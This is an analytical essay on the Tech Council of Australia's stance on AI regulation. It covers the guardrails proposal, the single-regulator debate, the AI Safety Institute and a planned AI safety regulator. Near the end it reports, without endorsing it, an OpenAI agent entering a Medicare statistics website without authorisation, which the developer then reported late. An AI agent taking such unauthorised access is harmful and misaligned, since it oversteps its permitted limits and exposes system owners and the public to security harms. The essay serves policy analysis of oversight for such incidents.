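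The Council was fairly accommodating in September 2024 compared with those two, because it welcomed a paper whose purpose was to introduce mandatory rules. Its position was close to that of its older rival, the Australian Information Industry Association, which supported clear, risk-based regulation flexible enough for innovation (AIIA's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024)).

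### The $45 billion to $115 billion estimate

When the government announced the proposal, it cited the Council's forecast of what generative AI could add to the economy each year by 2030. The news release, reproduced in Scimex's *Expert Reaction*, credits the forecast to the Council but not to Microsoft. The Proposals Paper repeats the forecast's range but omits "a year" and the 2030 date. Its footnote names both organisations and their 2023 report, *Australia's Generative AI opportunity*.

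Neither government document explains how Microsoft and the Council calculated the figure. The top of the range is more than two and a half times the bottom, so the figure evidently depends heavily on the assumptions. The government, like the Council in 2023, cited the figure without comparing economies with and without guardrails.

The same figure can therefore support opposite arguments. The Council had used it alongside its warning about lost investment. The government argued that low public trust was slowing the adoption of AI and that guardrails would help the country benefit from it. Either argument could be right, but the figure cannot settle the question because it does not measure how rules affect investment and adoption.

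### How the proposal ended

In November 2024 the Senate committee recommended an AI Act and rejected the domain-specific approach, which it expected to produce inconsistent rules with gaps between them. It adopted the method of defining high-risk AI that the Council supported, but recommended including general-purpose models on the list of high-risk AI. Some of the large developers had opposed this, partly because of the compliance burden. The committee replied that companies that could afford to build such models could afford to comply.

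The committee's Coalition members disagreed with the majority. In their *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds accepted that governing AI was a very serious challenge, but wanted a framework that protected security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without limiting AI's opportunities.

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission advised the government to pause the mandatory guardrails until it had finished reviewing existing laws for gaps. The commission regarded AI-specific regulation as a last resort. In December the government used its National AI Plan to drop the guardrails. It did not formally respond to the Senate committee, which had wanted the proposal turned into an Act, until 1 April 2026 (Australian Government (2026)).

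The outcome fits the Council's general argument for existing laws, but this does not show that the Council caused it. Other industry groups had made similar arguments. The Australian Institute of Company Directors also told the Senate committee that, even before the Proposals Paper, the Productivity Commission had recommended against Australian AI rules stricter than those overseas.

The government may have gone further than the Council asked when it dropped the ten guardrails. In September 2024 the Council told its members that it welcomed progress towards mandatory safeguards, and its questions were mostly about how they would work. Without its October submission, or a statement from it on the National AI Plan, it is hard to say whether the Council still wanted any of the guardrails by then.

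## Whether AI needs its own regulator

When the government dropped the guardrails in December 2025, it also gave up the idea of a central AI regulator. The Council had argued against one since 2023, though that year it also asked the federal government to create a new public body for AI.

People in this debate often confuse four kinds of body with very different powers. Suppose a company releases a model that can break into hospital computers. An expert group could advise ministers on whether the law covers this. A safety institute could test how often the model gets in. A coordinating office could get the health, police and technology departments to agree on a policy. Only a regulator could order the company to fix the model and penalise it for refusing.

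### The Council's objection to a single regulator

In its New South Wales submission, the Tech Council of Australia predicted that an AI regulator would lead to "siloed expertise and capability loss across government and regulators", and it told the federal government the same thing. If the government put its AI specialists in one agency, for example, the medical regulator would have fewer people who could examine a diagnostic program, and its managers might come to treat AI as another agency's job. Staff at the AI agency would understand the software but lack medical expertise.

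Kate Pounder told a panel that there was no such thing as a tech regulator, since every regulator has to deal with technology, InnovationAus reported. Later, in January 2024, she told SmartCompany that health experts should help set the testing rules for medical products. She said regulators in such fields had overseen new technology for decades and were "really good at it".

Some regulators partly agreed. DP-REG, a group through which Australian regulators share information, told the government in 2023 that AI required them to work together because they had complementary expertise. In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), ASIC, the corporate and financial regulator, preferred the two legislative options that would build on existing regulators' laws, which would also protect its own role. It said this would make clear who was responsible for what, though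 it conceded that an AI Act might regulate the AI supply chain more efficiently.

The Council also told the federal government that a single AI regulator would be out of step with how Australia regulates other things. This is only partly true. Australia has had an eSafety Commissioner for online harms since 2015, and its privacy regulator covers both banks and hospitals, although these also have specialist regulators. An AI regulator could work the same way. CHOICE proposed an AI Commissioner who would work with existing regulators, and ACCAN wanted an independent regulator with enough money to enforce the guardrails. A commissioner who lent specialists to the medical regulator would share expertise instead of keeping it in one agency. The Council's objection is therefore strongest against a badly designed regulator, though even a well-designed one would compete with other agencies for staff.

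In October 2024, under Damian Kassabgi, the Council repeated the objection in its submission on the guardrails. Swan (2024) quoted parts of the submission in *Time-Consuming and Costly*. The Council added that setting up a regulator would take time and money. It warned, as it had in New South Wales in 2023, that a new regulator would discourage existing ones from building wider skills in digital regulation. It also rejected an overarching AI Act, which it had not done in its September summary for members. Atlassian and the four biggest banks opposed such an Act too. The quoted passages do not include the Council's view of the ten guardrails themselves.

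The Council's alternative would also cost money, because every existing regulator would need people who understand AI. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, argued that this would take money, commitment and coordination that Australian agencies had not yet shown. They also pointed out that courts had decided almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination or consumer law. Even a regulator that knows its industry well therefore has little precedent to follow when applying those laws to AI.

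### Expert advice in place of a regulator

The Council wanted a new body, temporary or permanent, to give regulators expert help. Its members would have technical, legal, academic and industry backgrounds. The Council suggested that the federal government look to New South Wales, which had a chief data scientist and a framework for checking the state government's own AI projects. In its submission to that state, the Council recommended a similar model for advice and coordination, and cited the United Kingdom as a precedent. It did not propose giving these experts power over companies.

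In January 2024 the federal government announced an expert group with the different job of helping it develop options for the mandatory guardrails. Pounder asked for the group to include people with industry expertise so that the advice would be practical. The government set up the group that year and received its recommendations before publishing the Proposals Paper, according to Chambers' *Australian Government takes the next step to legislate AI in Australia* (2024).

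Pounder's request was reasonable, because people who build AI systems know which tests are feasible and which would produce only paperwork. They may also work for companies that would have to carry out the tests. Such a conflict of interest matters less in an advisory group than in a regulator, since ministers can ignore advice. But a group that drafts the options can still influence a decision by leaving one out.

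### The AI Safety Institute

Ministers announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2025. They said it would monitor and test emerging AI and share information about risks and harms, according to MLex's *New AI safety institute to respond to risks, harms, Australian government says* (2025). The government had left enforcement to existing regulators, Australia's ABC News reported. If the institute found a dangerous fault in a model, it would have to persuade the developer to fix it or pass the matter to another agency. Some news coverage made the institute sound much more powerful. Dudley-Nicholson's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* called it a "watchdog" that would make sure businesses did not break the rules.

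The institute's wide remit covers "upstream" risks, which come from what models can do and how developers train them, such as a model's ability to write malicious software. It also covers "downstream" harms, which people suffer when someone uses the systems, such as unfair rostering by a program. The institute's funding averages about $7.5 million a year for all of this.

Microsoft, a Tech Council member, welcomed Australia's AI safety institute. Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI safety institute* reports that the Business Council of Australia, a separate body, was among the groups that had called for one. The Tech Council's view is unclear. In 2023 it asked for technical experts to help regulators, and the institute does some of that work. The Tech Council had also endorsed independent assessments of AI systems, but as a practice that leading companies had adopted. A company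 that hires an auditor can choose what the auditor examines, which it could not do with a government institute that sets its own tests.

The government defended the arrangement with reasoning very like the Council's. In May 2026 Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, said the government had not created a single AI regulator because AI would be in "every single part of our economy", according to MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026). The institute would identify emerging risks, and the government would assign them to existing agencies. That works if an agency already has power over the risk, but Charlton's reasoning does not cover risks that fall outside every agency's powers.

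By then the government had also abandoned its plan for a permanent advisory body of AI experts. Its position in early 2026 matched the Council's on the regulator, but it had no permanent version of the expert body the Council had proposed instead. That February, the AI researcher Toby Walsh attacked the lack of safeguards in a National Press Club speech. He wanted independent guidance and more distance between politicians and large technology companies, according to *Australia at risk of 'supercharged' harm from unregulated AI, Toby Walsh warns* (Burgess, 2026).

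### Consultation and coordination in 2026

Two weeks before Walsh's speech, the Council had asked for nearly the opposite. *Tech Council of Australia Calls for Greater AI Consultation* (Smith, 2026) reports that Lucinda Longcroft, the Council's director of policy and government affairs, called for more consultation between government and industry. A Council survey of technology leaders found that only 7 per cent thought Australia was well prepared for future demands for AI. Longcroft wanted fewer obstacles and clearer regulation for companies investing in infrastructure such as data centres.

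Her comments were about jobs and investment, so they don't amount to a new statement against a regulator. Clearer regulation could come from better guidance, a new law or a regulator that publishes its decisions. Some business people who welcomed the government's change of course that July also wanted clarity. One of them, Jonathan Reeve of the retail software company Eagle Eye, said company boards were still asking what the rules were (Tarre (2026), in *Australia's tech leaders back Albanese's AI strategy*).

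The Office of AI, which Albanese set up that month in his own department, coordinates policy. It brings together the agencies designing the new AI standards and turning them into law, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. The first standards were to cover energy and water use in large data centres and copyright protection for Australian creators. The office is also responsible for getting companies to train AI in Australia. It may therefore have to weigh a strict standard against an investment the standard could deter, which is a good reason not to have the same office enforce the standards.

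In 2023 the Council complained that Australia had no way of coordinating AI policy. The office partly addresses that complaint. It is less clear whether it provides the expert help the Council requested, because officials can stop two departments from writing contradictory rules without knowing how to test a model.

### The Medicare breach and the November announcement

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent OpenAI had developed got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took information without authorisation. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a series of actions on its own. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a general public inbox, according to So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*. OpenAI later apologised for the breach and its slow response.

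Albanese described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said it was the first incident of its kind reported to a government. The cyber security minister, Tony Burke, said AI had cut the time needed to exploit a software flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). The three-month delay was arguably worse than the breach, because at that speed it was long enough for many others to find and use the same weakness.

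On 10 November the government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator. The regulator would enforce standards on every frontier AI company that wanted to operate in Australia. These companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place while they develop and release models;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- tell the government quickly about cyber security incidents and about models that behave in ways their developers did not intend;
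- let independent assessors test their models;
- publish their safety and security plans;
- keep up with changes to the standards.

The AI Safety Institute would run the independent tests and the regulator would impose penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government had not said how large the penalties would be.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. The review suggested a new criminal offence of "failure to prevent" harm, which a company would commit if a model it had developed did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. A developer that had tested and contained its agent properly would presumably have a defence. The government has not committed to creating the offence, because the recommendation it accepted was to consider options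 for reform.

The Australian Council of Trade Unions strongly welcomed the regulator (ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*). OpenAI, which belongs to the Tech Council, said it would work with the government on the legislation. Anna-Maria Arabia of the Australian Council on AI Strategy, which is separate from the Tech Council, said the standards would improve security. But she thought the regulator would be effective only if the country became part of the frontier AI supply chain, and she wanted companies to train models in Australia.

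News and web searches found no response from Kate Cornick, Scott Farquhar or the Tech Council to the announcement, so it is unclear whether they support it. The Council may have given its views to a parliamentary committee that was reviewing whether existing laws were adequate for AI and was due to report on 30 November, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

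### How the 2023 argument fares

The breach is a hard case for the Council's argument because no industry regulator was clearly responsible for OpenAI's agent. The Council had reasoned that the setting in which people use AI determines its risks and the right kind of regulator. *Australia urged to hold AI developers liable for harm* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the agent as experimental. Although the website belonged to a health scheme, the agent was not a medical product, so the medical regulator had nothing to approve. If the agent had broken into a bank, ASIC could have asked about the bank's defences but probably not about how OpenAI had built the agent.

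Voluntary reporting did not work well either. In 2023 the Council had listed shared reporting among the good practices of leading companies, citing the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI had founded with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Such a forum can help developers learn from one another's mistakes, but it does not require them to tell a government when an agent has entered its website.

Parliament could fix much of this without a new regulator, by requiring AI companies to report incidents to an existing cyber security agency and by amending the criminal law. The Associated Press reported in ABC News that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". If the criminal law does apply only when a person meant to break in, that is a gap in an existing law, and the Council recommended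 filling such gaps by amending the law.

A dedicated regulator does not fit that method, and the Council had opposed one in 2023 and 2024. But the planned regulator is much narrower than the one the Council had in mind. It would supervise frontier AI companies, while the medical regulator would still approve diagnostic programs and ASIC would still supervise banks. It would take little work away from existing regulators, since none of them seems to have been checking frontier models. The Council's fear of siloed expertise is therefore a weaker objection to this regulator than to one for all AI.

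Staffing is still a problem. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where people able to test these models would come from. The institute would do the testing, so the regulator might need fewer specialists, but it would then depend on another agency's findings when deciding whether to penalise a company.

One breach with minor direct effects is also little evidence for or against the Council's argument about whether employers, banks or hospitals need a central AI regulator.

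The Australian Information Security Association, which represents cyber security professionals, backed tighter regulation and mandatory reporting, but said policy should also cover smaller and specialised models. Some Australian companies that build such models may belong to the Council. If Parliament extended the regulator's powers to them, the regulator would become more like the economy-wide body that the Council opposed, and some of those companies might have to answer to both the AI regulator and their own industry's regulator.
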